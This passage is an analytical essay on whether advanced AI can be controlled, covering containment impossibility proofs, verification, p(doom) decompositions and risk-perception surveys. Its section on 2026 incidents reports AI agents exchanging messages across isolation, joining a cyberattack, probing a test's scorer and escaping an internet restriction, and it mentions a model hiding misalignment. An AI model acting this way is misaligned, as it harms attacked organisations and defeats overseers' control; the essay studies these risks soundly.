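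One is their definition of containment, under which a strategy contains a machine if it stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. A gatekeeper who blocked every program he couldn't confirm was safe would prevent all the harm but fail this definition, because he would also block harmless programs. Real gatekeepers work this way, such as the verifier described in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which admits only those small extensions to an operating system that it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. Such caution would make an AI system less useful, perhaps much less so if people wanted it for difficult work.

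Another premise is that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. This is plausible, but an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and being able to run every program doesn't mean actually running them all. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable.

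The theorem shows that no single checker is right about every program, but not that there is a particular program whose safety nobody can establish. Engineers can choose which system to build, so they only need a method that works for that system.

They could still choose badly. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute for more than 250 years. So nobody can certify today that the program is safe, however long they watch it run.

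The halting problem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If a program has a time limit, a checker can run it until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, on some programs, take nearly as long as running them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, add that checking a finite computer may require a much bigger one. Finite machines can therefore be checked in principle, but doing so may be impractical.

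Alfonseca and colleagues' argument depends most on the premise that a useful superintelligence would be too complex for *formal verification*, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They accept that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but they think a machine that takes in the state of the world to fight epidemics or poverty could not be restricted enough. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

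Melo and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but argue that developers could build a system from parts with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to stop. A model may lose that certainty when developers put it in a loop so that it can act as an agent, unless they force the loop to end. Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be writing a filter that captures what people want.

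Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes a more technical objection. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to *Rice's theorem*, under which no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox replies that containment depends on how a program computes as well as on its output. For instance, a program might write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so Fox thinks it is an open question whether containment is decidable. His objection is weaker against the harm theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove directly from the halting problem.

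Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky, playing an AI in a text chat, persuaded people to let him out in three of five experiments. These experiments are better evidence that human gatekeepers are unreliable than that containment is mathematically undecidable.

In practice, how well a checker detects unsafe programs depends largely on whether they are designed to fool it. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of them unsafe, and caught every unsafe one by watching each program for 128 steps. But when he generated programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that took less than the full time failed. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". This is only partly reassuring, because active loss of control involves systems that might well try to deceive whoever checks them.

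Self-modification makes verification even harder, because a proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves, and concludes that adding AI overseers does not solve the problem, because the overseers need verifying too. This again rules out a general procedure, but a developer could still forbid a system to make any change that lacks a proof, which would also block many useful changes.

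The public heard a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The text of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, explains that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm, but the headline omits this qualification. The final version of the paper, published in 2021, is a little more careful, with Alfonseca and colleagues saying in the abstract that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

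### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is close to 100%, collects impossibility results from fields such as control theory and computer science, and argues that a solution to the control problem would contradict several of them. He also says people must have both safety and control with 100% certainty, and thinks anything less is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake.

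Some of his proofs succeed only because the standard for control is so high. In one, somebody orders an AI system to disobey. Obeying that order means disobeying it, and vice versa, so no system can follow every order. Neither can a soldier. This has little to do with whether people can shut a system down, since "switch off" is not a contradictory order.

In another proof, Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would have to be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But people often predict a result without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A beginner who plays a chess program can't guess its moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Likewise, an operator may only need to know that a system will stay within certain limits. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible.

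Yampolskiy's argument that safety trades off against control is harder to dismiss. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, but they lose control if an AI system can overrule them for their own good. Partial compromises are common, though, such as a car that obeys its driver except when the driver tries to exceed the speed limit. Yampolskiy concedes that people could sacrifice some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". So he could agree with an optimist about how much control is possible but disagree about whether it is enough.

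Haider likewise argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Airlines don't have complete control of their aircraft in this sense, yet most people are willing to fly.

Yampolskiy can answer that people can learn from a plane crash, but no one would be left to learn from human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records him comparing permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He is right that small risks add up. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year means about a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

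But permanent control doesn't require the annual risk to be zero. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Yudkowsky took this into account when he said that a proof of impossibility would have to show that an AI system could not modify itself many times while keeping the cumulative probability of failure low. The arguments about contradictory orders and perfect prediction don't show this.

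Yampolskiy also thinks that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a book. This is a view about how much risk to accept, and a lack of proof is only weak evidence that control is impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano says that early failures to solve a problem reveal little about its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. He adds that such a proof might help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

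### Feeling in control

Experts who argue about whether AI can be controlled in principle can still misjudge how much control people actually have. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer called one such mistake the *illusion of control*. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, the workers who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

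Langer argued that people treat chance as if it were skill when a situation has features of a skilled task, such as choice, practice and competition. AI development has all of these features, but it also involves a good deal of real skill, so a developer who feels in control isn't necessarily making that mistake.

The lottery result also has other possible explanations. A high asking price isn't a stated probability, and the workers may have dreaded selling a winning ticket that they had picked themselves.

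In 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore pointed out a broader problem with earlier experiments, which had mostly put people in situations where they had little or no control, so that almost any error had to be an overestimate. When they varied how much control people had, participants overestimated it when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, which suggests that people are bad at judging their control but not always overconfident.

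Nobody can correct an expert's rating of controllability by subtracting a standard amount for the illusion of control, because whether experts overestimate or underestimate control depends on how much there actually is. A critic who cites Langer to dismiss a confident developer must first show that actual control is low, which is usually the point in dispute.

### Escapes and shutdowns in 2026

Several incidents at AI developers in 2026 give some direct evidence of how much control people actually have over AI systems. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI evidently had less control over its test than its staff believed.

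OpenAI also took some time to find out. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also published in August, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so this failure is partly evidence about whether developers correctly use the methods they have, as well as whether good methods exist.

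The developers were still able to stop their systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and within days announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported.

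An expert who had trusted containment should therefore have become less confident in it, especially since the September escape came after OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards and resumed training. The same expert could still reasonably be confident that developers can switch off current systems. The pauses also show that companies will accept some delay for safety, at least after an embarrassing failure.

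A more capable system might be harder to switch off. METR judged that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, so stopping them is weak evidence that people could stop a system that is trying to keep running. The disclosed incidents are also an incomplete sample, because developers can report only the failures that somebody noticed.

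## How two experts can give the same probability and disagree about control

An expert's overall probability of catastrophe (p) combines three judgements. They are the residual risk under a serious control effort (r), the risk without one (w), and the chance that people make the effort (q). In symbols,

p = q × r + (1 − q) × w

This is the law of total probability, which holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. Suppose a walker has a 5% chance of getting soaked with an umbrella and a 45% chance without one. If she remembers the umbrella half the time, her overall chance of getting soaked is 25%.

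### Experts A and B

Suppose two experts both think there is a 50% chance of a serious control effort. Expert A puts the probability of catastrophe at 11% without the effort and 9% with it. Expert B puts it at 19% without the effort and 1% with it. The equation gives 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 11% = 10% for A, and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10% for B.

The avoidable risk (w − r) is 2 percentage points for A and 18 for B. B's 10% depends on B's expectation of work that nobody has done yet. If both experts expected no effort, B's estimate would be 9 points higher and A's only 1 point higher.

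The two experts give the same overall probability only because they both put the chance of an effort at exactly 50%. If governments committed to the effort so firmly that both experts became certain it would happen, A's probability would fall to 9% and B's to 1%. If governments abandoned the idea, A's would rise to 11% and B's to 19%.

Experts can also agree about control and give different overall probabilities. Suppose A comes to accept B's figures of 19% without the effort and 1% with it, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will make the effort. A's overall probability is now 18.1%, against 10% for B. A newspaper would probably present A as more worried about the technology, although the two disagree only about how likely politicians and companies are to make the effort.

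An expert could even believe that a control effort would raise the risk of losing control, since a ban that stopped only law-abiding developers might leave a secret project in the lead. If this expert puts the risk at 5% without the effort and 15% with it, and thinks the effort is as likely to happen as not, the overall estimate is also 10%.

### A published forecast in three parts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has commented on all three judgements, which is unusual. In 2026 his team proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence until about 2040 under a deal each side could verify. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team puts the chance of something like this deal at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the deal, and thinks loss of control is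 more likely than not if the current race continues.

"More likely than not" isn't an exact figure, so this example uses 60%. Kokotajlo's overall probability would then be about 58% if he gives the deal a 5% chance, and 51% if he gives it a 20% chance. Someone who put the risk at 55% whatever anybody did would look much the same in a list of p(doom) figures. But on these numbers, Kokotajlo thinks the deal would reduce the risk by 45 percentage points. His overall figure doesn't show this because he expects the deal not to happen. This is a rough calculation because "total catastrophe" may cover more than loss of control, and people could still make some effort without a deal.

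*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort to control AI. At the first, countries cooperate for about ten years of safety work. At the second, the US government secures one to three years for that work. At the third, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety. At the fourth, a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power, and at the fifth there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% at the first level to 75% at the fifth.

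The equation works for any number of levels, because the overall probability is still the sum of the risk at each level multiplied by the chance of that level. But the avoidable risk depends on which levels the expert compares. It is 68 points between Greenblatt's two extremes, and would presumably be much smaller for someone who took the small team for granted and asked what a few extra months would add. So two experts' avoidable risks are comparable only if both experts are comparing the same levels of effort.

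Experts reacting to the proposed US–China deal doubt different parts of the equation. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Greenblatt as calling it a good plan that isn't likely to happen, which is a doubt about q. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, which is a doubt about r. He does think that a complete shutdown of advanced AI development has a chance of working. Either doubt would raise an expert's overall probability, but a reader couldn't tell which one from the total alone.

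### Four experts with one number

Each expert can also be more or less sure of the 10%. A *beta distribution* is a standard way to spread belief over the possible values of a probability, and its two parameters work like counts of catastrophes and safe outcomes. Beta(10, 90) describes someone whose evidence is worth about as much as 100 comparable cases, 10 of which ended in catastrophe. Beta(0.5, 4.5) also has a mean of 10%, but it describes someone whose evidence is worth only about five cases. For advanced AI, the counts only express the weight of the evidence.

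Both distributions have a mean of 10%, but the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for the first and 12 for the second. Someone with the narrow distribution is 80% sure that the probability lies between about 6% and 14%. Someone with the wide one is 80% sure that it lies between about 0.2% and 27%. This second person thinks there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the probability is below 1%, and a one-in-six chance that it is above 20%.

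The two experts would respond differently to new evidence. If one more comparable case ended in catastrophe, the firm expert's estimate would rise from 10% to 10.9%, and the unsure expert's from 10% to 25%.

If A and B can each be firm or unsure, there are four experts with one number:

| Expert | Overall probability | Without and with an effort | Avoidable risk | 80% range for the overall probability |
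|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, firm | 10% | 11% and 9% | 2 points | 6–14% |
| A, unsure | 10% | 11% and 9% | 2 points | 0.2–27% |
| B, firm | 10% | 19% and 1% | 18 points | 6–14% |
| B, unsure | 10% | 19% and 1% | 18 points | 0.2–27% |

An analyst could record the difference between firm and unsure experts with Belief and Plausibility instead, but would still need to ask about control.

The experts may be unsure about different things. If A were certain of the 11% and the 9%, A's overall probability could vary only between those two values as the chance of an effort changed, so the standard deviation could be at most 1 point. Even the firm A must therefore be somewhat unsure how dangerous AI is. The firm B might be unsure only about politics, because B's overall probability can range from 1% to 19% depending on the chance of an effort. But the unsure B's range extends above 19%, so that expert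 must also be unsure about the 19% or the 1%.

Real forecasters do hold views with this much structure. Some respondents to the survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* told Bates that their beliefs had two peaks. Bates recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. That research would help both unsure experts, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between A and B. They might learn that the risk without an effort is 40% and still disagree over whether an effort would reduce it to 36% or to 2%.

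### Is controllability just another probability?

Measured like this, controllability is just the difference between two conditional probabilities. Experts already know how to express these, so asking B for the 19% and the 1% requires no new mathematics.

An expert's overall probability of losing control doesn't reveal the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if people made an effort to prevent it. If an expert gives an overall probability of 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will make an effort, the residual risk could be anything from 0 to 20%. If the same expert thinks there is only a 10% chance of an effort, the residual risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, although the risk without an effort can't be above about 11%. So the less likely an expert thinks an effort is, the less we can infer from the overall probability about how much an effort would reduce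 the risk.

An analyst who knows the overall probability and both conditional ones can in theory calculate the chance of an effort as (w − p) / (w − r). For B this is 9 / 18, or 50%. For A it is 1 / 2, also 50%, but A's result is very sensitive to rounding. If A had rounded the overall probability down from 10.5%, the correct result would be 25%. Asking experts for the chance of an effort directly is safer.

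The two conditional probabilities also measure only whether an outcome can be prevented, not whether it can be limited or reversed. Suppose a control effort would not make a catastrophe less likely but would reduce the deaths from billions to millions. The avoidable risk would be zero, even though the effort would give people a good deal of control over the outcome. To measure this kind of control, a survey would also need questions about severity and recovery.

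### Does ignorance make a system uncontrollable?

Another objection is that uncertainty and controllability are one judgement, because nobody can control what they don't understand. If so, the unsure B in the table would be confused, since that expert claims to know little about AI but expects a control effort to work.

The best-known theoretical support for this comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) describe a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, or roughly, when their *entropy* is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this has one fixed response to each event.

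To prove this, suppose a successful regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes more uneven by using one of the responses slightly more often and the other slightly less. This would lower the entropy, but a successful regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible. So all of its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing worse.

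Conant and Ashby call the result a model because each event in the system has a matching action in the regulator. This is a very weak sense of the word, since it would include a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The theorem even allows a regulator that responds to every event in the same way. Their measure of success is also odd as an account of safety, because a regulator that caused the same disaster every time would have perfectly predictable outcomes and so count as fully successful.

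The theorem also doesn't prove the claim in its title. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call these regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point this out and prove a different result that covers every good regulator. They call something a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay forever within a set of states that an observer has labelled good. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

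However, the beliefs may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything or changing. An observer can say that it "believes" the door is in one of the good positions and never has reason to change its mind, but this adds nothing to saying that the doorstop works. The result therefore gives no reason to think that people must understand an AI system in any depth before they can control it.

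Conant and Ashby also argue that a regulator that acts only after something has gone wrong can never be perfect, because something must go wrong first. This point supports the objector more than the theorem does. A cow senses cold air on its skin and starts warming itself before its blood cools. If it produced heat only after its blood had cooled, the blood would have to cool a little every time. Developers who don't know what causes dangerous behaviour may likewise have to wait for a failure before acting, which is a poor method if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

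Still, people can understand a hazard without being able to control it, or control one they don't understand well. Geologists understand in some detail why volcanoes erupt, but nobody can stop a large eruption. In 2003 SARS was new and doctors had no vaccine, yet public-health workers contained it after it had reached four continents, and fewer than 800 people died. Influenza was far more familiar, but isolating patients does much less to stop it. *Avian Influenza* explains that people with influenza are contagious before they have symptoms, whereas people with SARS were not. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, concluded from a mathematical model that tracing patients' contacts works for SARS and smallpox but probably not for influenza.

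*Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* describes a 2004 study by Fraser and colleagues that identified three of the features of a disease that matter for control: the number of people each patient infects, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. These are properties of the disease itself and would be the same even if no scientist had measured them.

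An expert who knows little about AI should be unsure how large the avoidable risk is, which is different from believing that it is zero. The people fighting SARS were partly lucky, because isolation would have worked much less well if people had spread the disease before showing symptoms. Nobody knows yet which kind of problem AI poses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable system might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, which would be like a disease spreading without symptoms.

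### When an effort is a sign of danger

The equation uses the probability of catastrophe in futures where people happen to make an effort. A government deciding whether to act wants to know the probability of catastrophe if it made an effort. These two probabilities can be very different, because people are more likely to make an effort when AI is evidently dangerous.

Imagine an expert who thinks it equally likely that AI will prove dangerous or mild, and who expects people to find out which before they decide what to do:

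| How AI turns out | Chance of an effort | Catastrophe without an effort | Catastrophe with an effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently dangerous | 80% | 47% | 11% |
| Mild | 20% | 2% | 1% |

In 80% of the futures with an effort, AI is dangerous, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 1% = 9%. In 80% of the futures without an effort, AI is mild, so the conditional forecast is 0.2 × 47% + 0.8 × 2% = 11%. The overall probability is 10%, and all three answers match Expert A's.

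But this expert doesn't share A's view of control. If people made the effort however AI turned out, the risk would be the average of 11% and 1%, or 6%. If they never made it, the risk would be the average of 47% and 2%, or 24.5%. The effort would therefore remove 18.5 points of risk, slightly more than B expects. A survey that treated the difference between the conditional forecasts as the avoidable risk would report 2 points.

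The distortion can also make an effort look more effective than it is. Suppose that competent governments are likely to make an effort and would handle AI well even without one. Half of the possible futures have competent governments, with a 90% chance of an effort and a 2% risk. The other half have incompetent governments, with a 10% chance of an effort and an 18% risk. If the effort itself achieves nothing, the conditional forecasts are still 3.6% with an effort and 16.4% without, so the effort appears to reduce the risk by nearly 13 percentage points.

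This problem doesn't arise for A and B if both think an effort is equally likely no matter how dangerous AI proves to be or how competent governments are. Their conditional forecasts then match the effects of acting. When they don't match, avoidable risk can guide policy only if its two figures describe what would happen with and without action in the same circumstances.

People who study prediction markets have argued about this for years. Some of them favour *futarchy*, a proposal to choose policies by letting traders bet on what will follow from each option and cancelling the bets on options that aren't chosen. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight objects that such markets give only conditional probabilities. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post by Anders_H, illustrates this with a market on whether someone would attack the United States with nuclear weapons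 if Hillary Clinton became president. If Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affected both the election and the chance of an attack, the market would link her victory to the attack even though neither caused the other.

The economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, accepts in *Decision Selection Bias* that decisions require estimates of what each option would cause. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, he replies that the bias is rare if the people who make the decision can trade in the market. Prices should then reflect what the decision-makers know. This is a reasonable answer for a company choosing a chief executive next week, but it doesn't help much with a survey about AI, because the evidence that would prompt a control effort may not appear for years, so nobody answering today could take it into account.

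Another remedy is to choose by lottery, since a random choice can't depend on how dangerous AI is. A market would need a real lottery, because traders have to be paid according to what happens, but a survey can ask experts to imagine one. For example, it could ask, "Suppose a lottery had forced governments to make this effort, whatever the evidence of danger. What would the probability of catastrophe be?" Experts may find this harder to answer than an ordinary forecast, but the answer is much closer to what a government needs to know.

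Analysts should not put the answers to the lottery question into the original equation. For the expert in the table, weighting 6% and 24.5% equally would give about 15% overall instead of 10%. The expert's answers are still consistent, because people mostly make the effort where it is most useful, which lowers the true overall figure.

The AI Futures Project's games include both kinds of comparison. In about 100 games, players have acted as governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo recalls that about four ended with a rogue AI hiding on the internet and most of the world's data centres shut down under an international agreement made because of that AI. Someone who looked only at those games might conclude that international agreements and AI escapes tend to occur together.

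In about ten other games, the organisers stipulated that the United States and China already wanted a deal. These games are more like the lottery, because no escape had prompted the agreement. Kokotajlo says they went much better on average, although he thinks roughly two of them ended in an AI takeover. The games are weak evidence about AI itself, because there were few of them, their organisers favour the deal, and the person playing the AI systems can decide whether those systems are aligned.

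## How psychologists measure likelihood, certainty and control separately

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate how controllable a hazard is separately from how risky it is. Most respondents were members of the public, and most of the hazards were familiar ones such as smoking and nuclear power, so the answers reveal little about AI. But the questionnaires show which ways of asking separate the two judgements and which mix them.

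### Dread and the unknown

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why some technologies worry people much more than others. They asked members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) in Oregon and their husbands to judge the overall risk or benefit of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to pesticides. Participants then rated each one on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how controllable it is, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, how much people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

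Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online and kept close to the original wording. To measure control, they asked how far someone exposed to the risk could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". An airline passenger has almost no control in this sense, even though airlines and regulators control the risk of a crash very well. Similarly, an AI expert might think that no individual could do much about a loss of control but that governments could prevent it.

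Fischhoff and colleagues then used *factor analysis*. They took the average rating of each hazard on each scale and measured how strongly each pair of scales was correlated across the 30 hazards. They then looked for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for most of the correlations. A teacher does something similar when she notices that students with high marks in algebra tend to have high marks in geometry and physics too, and describes them as "good at maths".

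Two factors accounted for most of the pattern. Hazards scored high on *dread* if people saw them as catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. They scored high on *unknown* if people saw them as new, involuntary, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Lack of control became part of dread in later studies, such as Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors in 2013, and uncontrollability contributed more to dread than it had in 1978.

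Neither factor cleanly measures control or certainty. A hazard can score high on dread because it kills many people at once, even if people think they could easily prevent it. The unknown factor measures how well people understand a hazard, whereas certainty is how firmly someone holds an estimate. A person could be quite sure that a new food colouring is harmless, or very unsure of their chance of dying from something as familiar as heart disease.

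In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared three groups of lay people with 15 professional risk assessors. All four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine scales. The League members' and students' judgements of overall risk depended heavily on how dreaded and how deadly a hazard seemed. The professionals' judgements followed the number of people each hazard killed per year and were unrelated to any of the nine scales, including control. Which hazards the professionals considered controllable therefore could not be inferred from their risk judgements alone.

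This is the best evidence in these studies that experts' risk estimates can leave out their views on control, but it comes from only 15 people. AI experts may behave differently because they have no annual death counts to base their estimates on.

### What averages can hide

The two factors come from ratings averaged across people, so they describe differences between hazards. They need not be separate in any one person's mind. The table shows invented ratings of four hazards by two people, with dread first and unknown second:

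| Hazard | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 4 |

Suppose one person dreads unknown hazards most and another dreads well-known hazards most, so that each person's dread ratings perfectly predict their unknown ratings. If the two people's average ratings are uncorrelated, a factor analysis of those averages would find two separate dimensions, even though each person's ratings have only one. The usual form of factor analysis also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so the lack of correlation between the dread and unknown factors is no evidence that people judge them independently.

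Averaging ratings across people can also make relationships look stronger than they are, because differences between individuals cancel out. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) make this criticism of most earlier studies in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. They asked people in Santiago, Chile, to rate a range of hazards, and analysed the ratings with and without averaging. The factors explained less about how risky a hazard seemed when the researchers used individual ratings. They also explained less about why people disagreed than about why hazards differed. These two differences in explanatory power were similar in size.

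This second result is a problem for applying the factors to AI experts, because a survey about losing control of AI covers one hazard and many people who disagree about it. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned whether characteristics such as dread belong to the hazard, as earlier work seemed to assume. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*, used multilevel modelling, which estimates differences between people and differences between hazards in one analysis. *Participant-focused analysis*, however, reports that the two-factor model may also account for differences between people. Researchers would have to check this for AI experts, and they would need each expert's full set of answers, not just averages, to do so.

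### Twenty causes of death

Brown, Sillence and Pepper (2023), in *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, came closer to measuring the judgements separately. In May 2022 they surveyed an online sample chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 1,463 people. The survey covered 20 causes of death, including several cancers, heart disease, traffic accidents and nuclear attack. For each cause, participants used four sliders, each running from 0 to 100, to rate how much they could control their own risk of dying from it, how likely they were to die from it before age 81, how sure they were of that estimate, and how much they knew about the cause.

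Participants rated cancer in general and cardiovascular disease as almost equally likely to kill them, with averages of 51 and 48. But they thought cancer was largely beyond their control (33) and rated cardiovascular disease among the more controllable causes. Experts A and B differed in a similar way, giving the same probability but disagreeing about control. Participants rated deaths from drugs as highly controllable (89) and unlikely (8).

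All the correlations between the four ratings were weak:

| Ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and certainty | 0.27 |
| Certainty and control | 0.24 |
| Knowledge and control | 0.18 |
| Knowledge and likelihood | 0.12 |
| Certainty and likelihood | −0.14 |
| Control and likelihood | −0.18 |

The last correlation is only −0.18, so knowing how controllable someone thinks a cause of death is gives only a slight clue to how likely they think it is. The correlation would be close to −1 if "controllable" were just another way of saying "unlikely". The true relationships are probably somewhat stronger, because people place sliders carelessly and random errors weaken correlations.

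It is less clear how these correlations apply to individuals. The published margins of error are narrow enough to suggest that Brown and colleagues pooled nearly 28,000 separate ratings, about 19 per person. The correlation between control and likelihood could therefore come partly from differences between causes of death, since almost everyone thinks that drugs are controllable and unlikely to kill them. It doesn't show that people who feel more in control of a particular risk also think it less likely.

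The likelihood slider was labelled "very unlikely" at one end and "very likely" at the other, so its ratings aren't probabilities either. If the average ratings for cancer and cardiovascular disease were percentages, those two causes alone would kill about 99% of people before they turned 81. For the same reason, nobody could compare a p(doom) with the results of an AI expert survey that used a slider like this.

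### Risk that remains after maximum effort

Brown and colleagues also measured *perceived uncontrollable mortality risk*, the part of a person's risk of death that they believe they could not remove through their own effort. Participants estimated their chance of living to the average British life expectancy for their gender if they made the maximum effort to look after their health. The researchers subtracted this estimate from 100, so someone who answered 73 scored 27, roughly the average.

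This is a residual risk, like the 9% and 1% that Experts A and B expect to remain after a serious control effort. Participants are told to assume that they make the effort, so a smoker who doesn't intend to quit can still say that quitting would help. But participants aren't asked about the risk without the effort, so researchers need a second question to work out the avoidable risk. With only the first question, two people could both score 27 even if one thinks that neglecting their health would raise the risk to 30 and the other thinks it would raise it to 80.

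Brown and colleagues expected people who felt more in control of particular causes of death to have lower scores. They found this for all ten broad causes they looked at, but the correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.29. When they analysed the ten together, only perceived control over cardiovascular disease and over drugs and alcohol still predicted the score. Even with income and neighbourhood safety included, the analysis explained only about 14% of the variation in scores.

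One possible reason is that control over a cause matters little to someone who thinks it will never kill them. A teetotaller may feel completely in control of their risk of dying from drink, but maximum effort would not lower it. Brown and colleagues suggest other influences, such as upbringing and culture. Either way, the result suggests that it is better for AI surveys to ask experts directly for their overall estimate of residual risk. Working it out from their ratings of people's control over deception, self-copying and cyberattacks by AI systems would be risky.

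### A scale that mixes the judgements

*Effects of risk exposure on emotional distress among Chinese adults* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2020 survey of 2,774 people that measured "perceived controllability" with five questions, each on a seven-point scale. Two questions asked how far society could control COVID-19 and how far individuals could avoid it. The other three asked how familiar participants were with the disease, how likely the public was to catch it, and how much it would affect society. The researchers added the answers into a total between 5 and 35, and a higher total was supposed to mean more perceived control.

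The total can't separate control from likelihood. Suppose 7 is the most reassuring answer to each question. One person thinks the disease is controllable but expects it to spread widely and do great damage, so they give 7 to both questions about control, 3 for familiarity, and 1 each for likelihood and impact. Another thinks nobody could control the disease but expects it to infect hardly anyone, and gives 1 to both questions about control, 3 for familiarity, and 7 each for likelihood and impact. Both score 19, which was the average in the survey.

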